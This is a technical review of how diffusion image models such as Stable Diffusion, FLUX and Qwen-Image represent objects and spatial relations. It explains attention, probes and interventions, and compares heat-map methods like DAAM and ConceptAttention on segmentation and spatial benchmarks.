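# How Diffusion Image Models Represent Objects and Relations: Evidence from Attention and Activations

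## How a text-to-image model works and where its insides can be read

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Qwen-Image, produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. It starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time, using the prompt to guide each step. Engineers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, without writing rules for what words like "above" mean. What a model has learned about objects and their arrangement is in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in the intermediate results that the weights produce while a picture forms.

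Interpretability researchers try to work out what those intermediate results represent. The problem is unusually concrete for spatial relations. If a prompt asks for a square above a circle, the finished picture either has one or does not, and somewhere in between the word "above" has to become a difference in height. The hard part is telling whether the model uses information about the arrangement at a given point or only contains it there. An observer may be able to recover the information from that point even if the picture would come out the same without it.

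### From prompt to picture

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models on prompts of almost exactly the form "a red square above a blue circle". Their pipeline has the same parts as those of large public models.

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a separate language network that splits it into pieces, mostly whole words, and gives each piece a vector (a list of numbers) called a text token. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. CLIP always outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, so short prompts are padded and long ones are cut off. Later models use T5, a larger network trained on text alone, or a large language model. All of these encoders mix information between words, so the vector for "circle" may already contain information about "blue"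 and "above" before image generation begins.

The picture starts as a compressed version called the latent image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent image for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, about a forty-eighth as many numbers as the pixels need. Generation begins by filling this grid with random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a researcher can rerun the same generation with one thing changed.

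The next component, the denoiser, is the network that removes a little noise at each step. In older models it is a U-Net, which processes the grid at several resolutions, and in newer ones it is a diffusion transformer, which cuts the grid into small patches. Both hold one vector, called an image token, for each small patch of the picture. To train the denoiser, engineers add known amounts of noise to the latents of real pictures and adjust the weights until the network predicts the noise from the noisy latent and the caption. (Many recent models instead predict a closely related quantity, the direction from noise to picture.) During generation, the program subtracts part of the predicted noise and feeds the result back into the network. Wang, Fan and Pan use 14 of these steps; Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, use 30 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The early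 steps work on nearly pure noise, and the late ones on a nearly finished picture.

Most models use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The program subtracts the empty-prompt prediction from the prompted one, multiplies the difference by a number greater than one, and adds the result to the empty-prompt prediction. This pushes the picture harder towards what the prompt describes.

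After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt, so the denoiser must determine which object goes on top before decoding begins.

Researchers can read the model's internal values at any of these stages. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a software toolkit for recording or altering numbers in the text encoder, the U-Net, the latents and the decoder. The most interesting of these numbers are the hidden activations, the vectors that the denoiser computes for each token at each layer and step. There are a great many of them because the whole network runs again at every step.

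### Attention, with a worked example

Words reach the picture through attention, an operation that lets each token gather information from other tokens. Its formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network computes a query for each image token by multiplying the token's activation by a learned matrix. It computes a key and a value for each text token in the same way, using two other learned matrices. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables. The score between an image token and a text token is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query. Without this division, longer vectors would give more extreme scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output for each image token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

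Suppose an image token in the upper half of the grid has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of "square", "above" and "circle", and d is 64. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This example leaves out the other words of the prompt, which would also receive some weight. A map of the attention to "square" would show a bright spot at this position.

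To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses single numbers as values instead of vectors: 0.01 for "square", 1 for "above" and 1 for "circle". The output is 0.67 × 0.01 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 1, or about 0.34. "Square" has two-thirds of the weight but supplies only 2% of the output. With real vectors, a heavily weighted word whose value vector is close to zero also produces a bright spot on the attention map while adding almost nothing to the image there.

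In experiments, setting a word's value to zero has a different effect from deleting the word before the softmax. Setting the value of "square" to exactly zero would leave the output at about 0.33. Deleting the word would pass its weight to the other two words, raising their weights to 0.73 and 0.27 and tripling the output to 1. So a word that contributes no content can still affect the output by reducing the weight on the other words. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a very large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

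A layer runs several attention operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A head's query and key matrices determine the attention weights, and so how much the head reads from each token. Its value matrix and the output matrix that follows determine what it writes into the image token. An attention map shows only the weights, so learning what a head contributes also requires examining the value and output matrices.

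The formula also gives the same result whatever order the text vectors come in, because it is a weighted sum. "Red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" would therefore give identical pictures if their text tokens were the same five vectors rearranged. The text encoder has to put the difference between the two prompts into the vectors themselves.

### Cross-attention and joint attention

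In Stable Diffusion up to SDXL and in the PixArt family of diffusion transformers, text and image tokens interact exactly as in the example above. In these models' cross-attention layers, image tokens supply the queries, text tokens supply the keys and values, and no information flows back into the text. Image tokens exchange information with one another in separate layers. The text encoder runs only once, so the same vector for "square" enters the cross-attention layers at every step. In a PixArt-style denoiser, as Wang, Fan and Pan point out, cross-attention is also the only route from the words to the picture, which makes it an obvious place to look.

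Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image instead use joint attention, which places text and image tokens in one sequence. Every token supplies a query, a key and a value. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the table of attention weights into four blocks: text attending to text, text attending to image, image attending to text, and image attending to image.

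This changes what a map means. The weights of an image token now sum to one over words and picture together, so words compete with the rest of the picture for attention. Li and colleagues measure how much attention goes to each part of the input, which they call attention mass. Their averages for short prompts in Qwen-Image imply that text of every kind receives only about 24% of the attention that image tokens give out. The text tokens also change from layer to layer, taking in content from the half-formed picture. A map for "square" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows attention to a fixed description, while in Qwen-Image it shows attention to a slot that held "square" at the start but may no longer hold it twenty layers later.

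### What a map, a probe or an intervention can establish

One of the three kinds of evidence in this field is a match between an attention map and a region of the picture. Researchers display the weights that image tokens give to the word "square" as a small image, then measure how well its bright area covers the square that the model drew. They often use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

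A good match shows that a word and a place go together but, as the worked example explains, not that anything of substance passed between them. The direction of influence can also be unclear. Late in generation, the square is already visible in the latent, and its image tokens may attend to the word "square" because they have come to resemble squares, long after something else determined where the square would go. The number of maps creates another problem. The largest model of Wang, Fan and Pan has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which over 14 steps produces 2,016 maps for every text token, or twice as many counting the empty-prompt runs of classifier-free guidance. Researchers have to choose among these maps or average them, and an average can show a tidy pattern that no single head has. Xiao and Legrady, who build tools for viewing such maps, describe them as a useful signal but not a true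 outline of the object, and caution that viewers may overread them as proof of cause.

Probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a property from hidden activations, provide another kind of evidence. They are usually linear. To train one, a researcher generates a few thousand pictures, records the activations at one layer and one step, labels each picture (square above circle, or not), and fits the probe on some of the pictures and tests it on the others. If the probe succeeds, the property is present at that point in a form that is easy to extract. This does not show that later layers use the property, because the probe is separate from the denoiser and does not affect the picture it draws. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the property is absent, since the activations may contain it in a form that a linear predictor cannot read.

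Probes need controls because they can succeed for uninteresting reasons. At a late step the latent already contains the picture. Even an untrained network with random weights passes on a scrambled copy of it, and a probe may well recover the square's position from that copy. Researchers therefore train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design and measure how much better it does on the trained one. Only the difference reflects anything the model learned. A probe may also pick up on the prompt. If every prompt with "above" in the probe's training set led to a square on top, the probe may be detecting the word and not the layout. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by testing the probe on pictures that don't match their prompts, or on pairs of objects that weren't in its training set.

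In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's internals during generation and compares the image with one from an unmodified run with the same seed. Common interventions remove an attention head, copy activations from one run into another (patching), or add a vector that represents a concept (steering). If removing one head disrupts which object appears above or below another but leaves colours and shapes intact, that head helps place objects. An attention map or a probe could not have shown this.

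Interventions can also mislead. Removing almost any part of the model damages the picture somewhat, so an experiment that removes one head should also remove other heads for comparison and check whether the properties that should survive do. If nothing changes, the head may have no effect, or other heads may have compensated for its removal. An intervention that produces an effect may also do so differently from the way the model normally does. Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to characters drawn by SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. For the lion Simba, it succeeded in the early, resolution-reducing blocks of the U-Net; for Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the late, resolution-restoring ones. These results show where an intervention can add spectacles, but they don't establish that the model stores its concept of spectacles in either set of blocks.

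### Which relations

"Relation" covers several things in this literature, and a mechanism that works for one may not work for another. Attribute binding means matching each property to the right object, so that a prompt for a red square and a blue circle doesn't produce a blue square. Sending "red" and "square" to the same region of the image would be enough. Spatial relations such as "above" and "left of" are harder because they compare two regions, and swapping the objects makes the description false. Actions such as "a dog chasing a cat" also involve roles, but these show more in posture, direction and contact than in position.

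Other relations, such as "behind", or "on" in the sense of support, are three-dimensional. Seen from a high camera, a cup standing on a table may appear in the middle of the tabletop, with the table's far edge above it in the picture. A model that had learned only to put cup pixels above table pixels would get this wrong. Some recent tests therefore score different kinds of spatial relation separately. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces one such test, SpatRelBench, which scores the arrangement of several objects, the direction each one faces, and their order in depth.

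"Left of the chair" can mean the viewer's left or the chair's own left. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) compares these two frames of reference for front, back, left and right. The tested models placed objects correctly 63.0% to 64.5% of the time when the relation was relative to the camera, but only 36.4% to 46.5% when it was relative to an object. Accuracy fell most for left and right, by about 26 points each.

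### How reliably current models place objects

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the benchmark that most developers use to report this ability. It has 553 short prompts, built from templates and divided into six groups: single object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding. Each of the 100 position prompts names two everyday objects and one of four relations (above, below, left of, or right of). An object detector finds the two objects in the generated picture, and a program compares the centres of their bounding boxes, requiring a minimum distance between them. In 2023 this procedure agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. No model tested in the paper scored above 0.15 on position or 0.35 on attribute binding. IF-XL tended to put the first-named object on the left regardless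 of the relation in the prompt.

Position scores have risen considerably since. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists 0.22 for FLUX.1-dev (released in 2024), 0.73 for its successor FLUX.2-dev, 0.76 for Qwen-Image and 0.86 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 0.85 for the model it introduces. Part of the remaining error comes from the text side of the system. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), Qwen-Image's score rises from 0.76 to 0.87 when its own prompt-rewriting tool expands the request, and to 0.93 with the paper's proposed conditioning method.

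The largest jump comes from reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards a model for pictures that pass a check. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's position score from 0.23 to 0.96. The training did more than select the model's luckier attempts, since 24 of the 100 position prompts had not produced one correct picture in 32 tries beforehand, and all of them did afterwards. It is less certain how well the skill carries over to other kinds of prompts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a related comparison, acknowledges that its prompts follow the same GenEval templates as the training and so do not test complex or reworded relations.

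GenEval has also become less accurate. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected over 23,000 human judgments and found that GenEval's overall scores now fall as much as 17.7 points below them. The object detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and it misses a correctly placed toothbrush floating above a bus. The position rule also limits how much two objects' bounding boxes may overlap, so it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit in which the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 pictures correct after GenEval had rejected them. These errors lower scores, but developers can also raise scores by tailoring prompts to the benchmark. For example, the instructions for the prompt rewriter in *Lens* (2026) ask for pictures that a model can render "in a way that GenEval can verify".

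Results are less encouraging on harder tests with other judges. GenEval 2 combines up to three kinds of object with counts, colours, materials, actions and relations, including "behind" and "in front of". People judged the results in the table below. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialGenEval, whose prompts are about 60 words long and impose ten spatial and other constraints at once. A vision-language model then answers a multiple-choice question on each constraint, where guessing would score about 20%.

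| Model | GenEval, position (%) | GenEval 2, position (%) | SpatialGenEval, position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 15 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 34 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 76 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | no score given | 70.2 | 55.5 |

The best of the 23 models on SpatialGenEval, Seed Dream 4.0, reached 57.2% on position. Occlusion, where one object must partly hide another, stayed near 30% for most of the stronger models. Some of these errors are the judge's mistakes, since its answers matched people's only 73% of the time on the group of questions that includes occlusion. Actions came out better than positions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drawing 86.7% of the verbs in GenEval 2 correctly. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collected the prompts that are hardest for current systems. On those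 about space and three-dimensional form, such as a drawing in three-point perspective, the best image model, GPT-Image-2.5, met every requirement in 18.4% of cases. Having a language model rewrite the prompts first more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score but lowered its score on these prompts to 12.5%, which suggests that unclear wording did not cause the failures.

So a good model in 2026 usually puts two ordinary objects where a short prompt asks, but in crowded scenes it fails perhaps two times in five. *Draw and Tell* (2026) examined pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 [klein] that GenEval's scorer had rejected on position prompts. Where both objects were present, the models had mostly drawn them on top of one another and seldom on the wrong side. The median overlap of the objects' bounding boxes was about 0.65, compared with 0.21 or 0.22 in accepted pictures. This looks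 more like a failure to give the two objects separate places than a confusion of left and right.

Studying a model's internals requires open weights, meaning that the developer has released the trained network for anyone to download and run. A researcher who can use a model only through a web service sees only the prompt and the picture, and cannot record an attention map, train a probe or remove a head. This rules out the GPT-Image and Nano Banana families. Much of the work on internals has used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which place objects badly, or small models that researchers trained themselves. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev are open and get simple relations right most of the time, so researchers can now apply the same methods to large models that succeed.

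## Heat maps that show where a word lands in the picture

A heat map combines a word's many attention maps into a single picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads, a run of 50 steps produces 6,400 maps for each word. Researchers usually test heat maps by segmentation, turning the bright area into an outline and comparing it with the object's outline.

### Adding up the attention maps

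*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), the method that later papers most often use as a comparison. DAAM is meant to show which parts of an image each word influences most. The paper first considers two standard techniques. One changes the input slightly and compares the outputs, but in pilot experiments even small changes produced a very different picture. The other computes gradients, which measure how much each pixel would change with each input. This would take a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel, across all the denoising steps. DAAM instead uses attention weights, which require almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them.

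The method has four steps:

1. During generation, record the attention weights that the image tokens give to the word, in every cross-attention head and layer and at every denoising step.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture. The U-Net works at several resolutions, so some maps are much coarser than others, and smooth interpolation fills in the missing pixels.
3. Add up all the enlarged maps, pixel by pixel.
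4. For a sharp outline, keep only the pixels whose total reaches a chosen fraction of the highest total.

In symbols, for one word:

D(x, y) = Σ A(x, y)

mask(x, y) = 1 if D(x, y) ≥ τ · max D, otherwise 0

Here A is one enlarged attention map, the sum runs over all heads, layers and steps, and τ is the chosen fraction. If the brightest pixel has a total of 50 and τ is 0.4, the mask includes every pixel with a total of 20 or more. Because the threshold depends on the word's own maximum, every word gets an outline, even if the model left its object out, so readers can't tell from a DAAM outline that an object is missing.

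Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 pictures from captions in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and another 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random, which produced scenes that were probably not in the training data. Two annotators outlined the objects by hand. The score is the mean IoU between the DAAM outline and the annotator's, as a percentage. For example, if an object covers 100 patches and the outline covers 120, including 85 of the object's patches, the IoU is 85/135, or 63%.

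The best threshold was 0.4. For objects in COCO's 80 categories, DAAM scored 64.8 on the ordinary captions and 60.8 on the scrambled ones, which is good for a model that wasn't trained to outline objects. Marking the whole picture as the object scored 20.4 on the ordinary captions. CLIPSeg, a segmenter trained on outlined images, reached 78.6, and STEGO, which learned to segment without labels, reached 35.8. The comparison with STEGO slightly favors DAAM because DAAM, unlike STEGO, starts from the nouns in the prompt.

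Many words don't refer to something with a clear outline against which a map could be checked. It is unclear, for instance, whether "running" covers only a runner's legs or the swinging arms too. Tang and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the maps. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three raters scored how well the highlighted area reflected each word, on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". Maps for verbs, adjectives and nouns were rated close to "good" or slightly above it, and maps for numerals and adverbs nearer to "fair". Over 90% of the ratings for the first group and over 80% for the second were at least "fair". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings show only that the maps are plausible, since a map for "quickly" might suit "running" just as well.

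This part of the study has no scores for prepositions such as "above" and "under", the words that matter most for spatial relations. Raters could mark a word as too abstract to judge, and the word was excluded if even one of three raters did so. Prepositions drew many of these answers, and only six other parts of speech had enough ratings to score.

### Words that are not in the prompt

DAAM can only draw maps for words that the user typed. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, removed this limit. Suppose the prompt is "monkey with hat walking" and a researcher wants to find the monkey's mouth. The program generates the picture as usual and saves the queries of the image tokens. It then encodes a second text, "mouth", multiplies it by each head's key matrix to get new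 keys K′, and computes

softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d)

It sums the resulting maps as DAAM does. The second text does not affect the generated picture. If the two texts are identical, the result is the DAAM map.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of 600 pictures from one-object prompts and one generated from 1,100 COCO captions. DAAM scored 66.2 on the first set and 48.4 on the second, while the open-vocabulary maps scored 70.4 and 58.2. Without their two final clean-up stages, the open-vocabulary maps scored the same as DAAM.

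Replacing the word itself improved the scores much more. For each type of object, the researchers took one hand-outlined picture and adjusted the token's vector by gradient descent until its heat map matched the outline, which took less than a minute. On new pictures, these learned tokens scored 82.5 and 69.2. For people, the IoU rose from 19.7 with the word "person" to 60.9 with the learned token. The image tokens evidently contained far more information about where the person was than the ordinary word picked out, so a poor heat map may mean only that the word is poorly suited to locating the object.

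Tests of each U-Net resolution separately support this reading. On the one-object pictures, maps from the layers that work on a 32 by 32 grid scored 30.5 with the class names and 71.7 with the learned tokens. Maps from the coarser 16 by 16 layers scored 71.5 with the class names alone, slightly more than maps from all the layers together. Tang and colleagues had found that every layer helped, so the best choice of layers seems to depend on the model and the test.

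Open-vocabulary maps also show that an accurate map isn't evidence of a word's "influence" on the image. A map for "mouth" can accurately locate a mouth even when the word wasn't in the prompt and so can't have caused the mouth to appear. DAAM's maps come from the same calculation, so their accuracy shows that the image tokens in a region match the word's key, which would be true whether or not the word had put the object there.

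*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) looks for social bias by computing one map for a profession in the prompt and another for a gender or race that is typically not in the prompt. It interprets overlap between the two maps as a sign that "the same pixels are influenced by both concepts during generation". But a word outside the prompt has no influence on the pixels. And in a portrait of a nurse, the maps for "nurse" and "woman" should both fall on the only person there, whatever the model had learned about nurses.

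### Choosing among the heads

DAAM gives every head equal weight, although heads differ in what they respond to. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, measured these differences in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose 34 visual concepts, such as animals, colours, materials and weather conditions, and had a language model list ten words for each. They then generated 2,100 pictures and, at every step, repeated the following procedure for each of the 128 heads:

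1. Pick one word at random for each concept, for example "white" for colour, and pass it through the head's key matrix.
2. Compute how much attention the image tokens would give to each of the 34 words in that head.
3. Average each word's attention over the whole picture.
4. Add one point to the head's score for the concept with the highest average.

With 50 steps per picture, each head adds a total of 105,000 points, divided among the 34 concepts. Each concept then has a list of 128 numbers, rescaled to a fixed total, which the paper calls a head relevance vector. The scores depend on which concepts are listed, because a head that responds mainly to something outside the list still adds a point to one of the 34 at every step.

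The scores so far describe only what the heads respond to. To test whether the heads also affect the picture, Park and colleagues multiplied a head's attention to the meaningful words by −2, so that the head subtracted twice what it would normally have added, and did this to more and more heads. One picture lost its copper look after they altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials, but when they started with the least relevant heads, the look survived until they had altered 71. Similarity scores between pictures and words showed the same pattern for other concepts, with 30 to 150 pictures per measurement. In the larger SDXL, which has about 1,300 cross-attention heads, a sofa vanished after they altered the 211 most relevant heads, but when they started with the least relevant, it lasted until they had altered 711.

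The relevance scores also helped with ambiguous words. For example, Stable Diffusion tended to draw fruit when a prompt used "Apple" to mean the company. The researchers scaled each head's attention to the word by twice its relevance to brand logos minus its relevance to fruits. Over ten such prompts with ten seeds each, people judged 15.9% of the pictures to have the wrong meaning, down from 63.0%. This is evidence that the model uses these heads to determine what kind of thing a word refers to, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model decides where to put that thing.

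In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (April 2026), Park, Ko and colleagues, from the same group, averaged only the 30 heads most relevant to animals and compared the result with DAAM on 100 pictures of single animals. At the best threshold, mean IoU was 77.7, up from 75.4 with DAAM. The 30 least relevant heads still outlined the animals fairly well, scoring 61.7.

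The gain is fragile. With the same threshold, 20 heads scored 70.0 and 40 heads scored 74.1, both below DAAM with all 128 heads, and the researchers chose the number 30 using the same 100 pictures. The reference outlines came from another model, Grounded-SAM. One example in the paper is more persuasive than the average score. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion drew both a rodent and a computer mouse, and DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The heads for animals highlighted only the rodent, and the heads for electronics highlighted only the device. Averaging over all the heads had hidden this distinction.

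Equal weighting causes more trouble in larger models. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power*, found that segmentation methods developed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 performed poorly on SDXL, PixArt-Sigma and FLUX, and sometimes worse than on the older model, although the newer models draw better pictures. Their remedy is to weight each head by what it contributes to the layer's output. The output for an image token is the sum of one vector from each head, so they take the dot product of the head's vector with the whole sum:

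weight of head n = (AₙVₙWₙ) · output

Aₙ holds the attention weights, Vₙ the values, and Wₙ the head's part of the output matrix. A head that attends strongly to a word but adds almost nothing to the image token now contributes little to the heat map. The weights can also vary across positions in the picture.

Meng and colleagues identify a second problem with comparing scores between words. To divide a picture between "cat" and "grass", a program has to compare their scores, but words for foreground objects tend to score much higher across the whole picture. In one example, the lowest score for "cat" was almost as high as the highest score for "grass". The usual correction rescales each word's map to run from 0 to 1. This can go wrong because a special token at the start of the prompt acts as an attention sink, taking a share of the attention that varies across the picture.

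Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image token on the cat's face gives 0.70 of its attention to the start token, 0.24 to "cat" and 0.06 to "grass", while one on the lawn gives 0.92, 0.03 and 0.05. The raw map for "grass" is then brighter on the cat than on the lawn. Leaving out the start token and rescaling the rest to sum to one corrects this, giving "grass" 0.20 on the cat and 0.63 on the lawn. *RefAM* (2025) applies a related correction to newer transformers by discarding the maps of words such as "the", which can also act as sinks.

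### Concept tokens in joint-attention models

In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text tokens change from layer to layer, so a researcher can't make a heat map for a word outside the prompt just by comparing saved queries with that word's key. Adding the word to the prompt would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this by adding extra tokens that receive information from the picture but send none back. The user chooses a few single-word concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. In every joint-attention layer, these concept tokens go through the same learned matrices as the text tokens, which gives them queries, keys and values. They then attend to the image tokens and to one another:

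o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x, k_c]ᵀ) [v_x, v_c]

The subscript c stands for the concepts and x for the image, and the brackets join the two lists. The image and prompt tokens continue to attend only to each other, so adding the concepts does not change the picture. Each concept token then passes through the rest of the layer, again with the weights meant for text, and the updated token enters the next layer.

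The heat map doesn't use the attention weights directly. It compares the outputs of the attention operation, meaning the mixture of values that each token has gathered:

map = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

For each image token, the program takes the dot product of its output with each concept's output, and a softmax turns these dot products into shares. For example, if an image token's output is (2, 1) and the outputs for "dog" and "grass" are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 4 and 1, and the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05. The program then averages over layers to produce the final map.

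Helbling and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories. They compressed each photograph into a latent image, added noise, and passed it through FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. They specified which object was in the photograph, and the program had to separate it from a fixed list of background concepts. They also used PascalVOC photographs, some with one type of object and some with several. The table gives mean IoU as a percentage.

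| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention weights | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention map without words | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | not applicable |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

DINO is a vision model trained on pictures without any text, so its attention map doesn't depend on a word. It still came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation and beat every other method in the table. Most of these photographs show a single object in the middle, so a method can do well by finding whatever stands out. The last column reports a better test of whether a map depends on its word, because the program has to assign each patch to one of several objects. ConceptAttention's lead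 is much larger on that test. DAAM's 11.0 is probably due in part to the uneven scores that Meng and colleagues describe, since the test compares words directly.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, suggest why it works. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing value vectors scored 29.7 and comparing attention weights scored 59.9. Comparing outputs, which combine where a token attends with what it receives from there, scored 71.0. Concept tokens that attended only to the picture scored 62.0, and those that attended only to one another scored 34.9. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention between the concepts pushes them apart, which keeps them from matching the same patches. A medium amount of noise worked best, even though less noise would have hidden less of the photograph.

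The 11-point gap between attention weights and outputs may overstate the method's advantage, because some of it could come from the direction of the attention weights. The raw weights in the test come from matching text queries with image keys, so they measure how the words distribute their attention over the picture. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that weights from image queries to text keys, the direction DAAM uses, give fuller outlines in Stable Diffusion 3.

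### Which layers locate words best

*Seg4Diff* examines joint-attention models layer by layer. For each test photograph, the researchers wrote a prompt listing what was in it, such as "car mountain sky water". They added noise to the photograph, ran one denoising step, averaged the heads of a single layer, and labelled each position with the word that received the most attention there. In Stable Diffusion 3, the middle layers gave the best maps, with a clear peak at layer 9. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also peaked at layer 9, and FLUX.1-dev did best at layers 12 and 17 of the 19 the researchers examined. This fits Helbling and colleagues' finding that deeper joint-attention layers in FLUX gave better maps, though their map combining several layers beat any single layer's.

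Using layer 9 alone, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 89.2 on PascalVOC and 62.0 on COCO objects, compared with 82.9 and 57.3 for iSeg, a more elaborate method built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It scored only 26.5 on the crowded street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. FLUX scored lower than Stable Diffusion 3 on all five datasets, which again shows that a better image generator doesn't necessarily give better heat maps.

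In layer 9, different heads covered different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears and its legs, and their average covered the whole animal. Averaging these heads is therefore less crude than averaging across all the layers of a U-Net.

*Seg4Diff* also blurred one layer's attention along the prompt, so that an image token attending to "bear" also attended to the neighbouring words, while its total attention to text stayed the same. Blurring layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly caused small changes. Layer 9 also has unusually large value vectors for text tokens compared with image tokens, which would allow the words to change the picture more there. These results are good evidence that the model uses this layer's attention to bring the content of the prompt into the image. They don't show that the shape of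 the map decides where an object goes, because the blur mixed up the words and left each image token's total attention to text unchanged.

More recent work has improved the outlines while reading the same information from the model. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) starts with maps from ConceptAttention or *Seg4Diff*, which typically have hollow objects and colours that leak from one label into the next. It averages the maps over several noise levels, then compares each patch with typical patches of the same concept, collected automatically from unlabelled photographs. Finally, it lets confident patches influence similar but uncertain ones. Across six benchmarks, this raised mean IoU by an average of 4.0 points for ConceptAttention and 4.5 for *Seg4Diff*.

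Chakraborty, Che and their co-authors conclude that the model contains the missing information and that earlier methods lost it while producing the outline. The tokens learned by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also support this conclusion. But the improvement comes from comparing parts of pictures with one another, so the final outline depends less on the word than the original map did. A method that scores higher for this reason is a better segmentation tool, but researchers may learn less from it about how the model handles the prompt.

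### What a good segmentation score proves

A high score shows that some of the model's internal vectors line up with the region a word describes, and that a simple calculation can recover that region. When the picture contains several objects, it also shows that the vectors distinguish one object from another. These results are evidence that the model represents "dog" as something with a place in the picture.

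A map can match the dog's position without having put the dog there. The scores for ConceptAttention and *Seg4Diff* come from photographs, where the dog's position was fixed before the model received the image, so they only show that the model can recognise the dog's region. DAAM is tested on generated pictures, but its maps add up every step of generation, including late steps when the dog is already visible. ConceptAttention's maps can't have a causal role, because its concept tokens are designed not to affect the picture.

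Diffusion models also divide pictures into objects without using words. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) describes a family of methods that segment images using only the model's internal image features. In Stable Diffusion 3, even padding tokens, which fill the unused part of the prompt, produce tidy maps. *Seg4Diff* ran the model with only padding tokens and found that different tokens attended to different objects or parts of objects. Since a token with no meaning can produce a neat bright region, such a region over a bear would be weak evidence that the meaning of "bear" had shaped it.

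Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method from 2022, copies attention maps from one generation into another to keep the layout, which comes close to a causal test. None of the segmentation scores involve such a test.

The scores are even less informative about relations. If a model is given the prompt "a square above a circle" but draws the circle on top, the heat maps for "square" and "circle" can still fit their objects perfectly, so the mean IoU would be as high as for a correct picture. The word "above" has no region of its own to outline. Comparing the two maps would show which object is higher, which is already visible in the picture, but not how the model arrived at that order.

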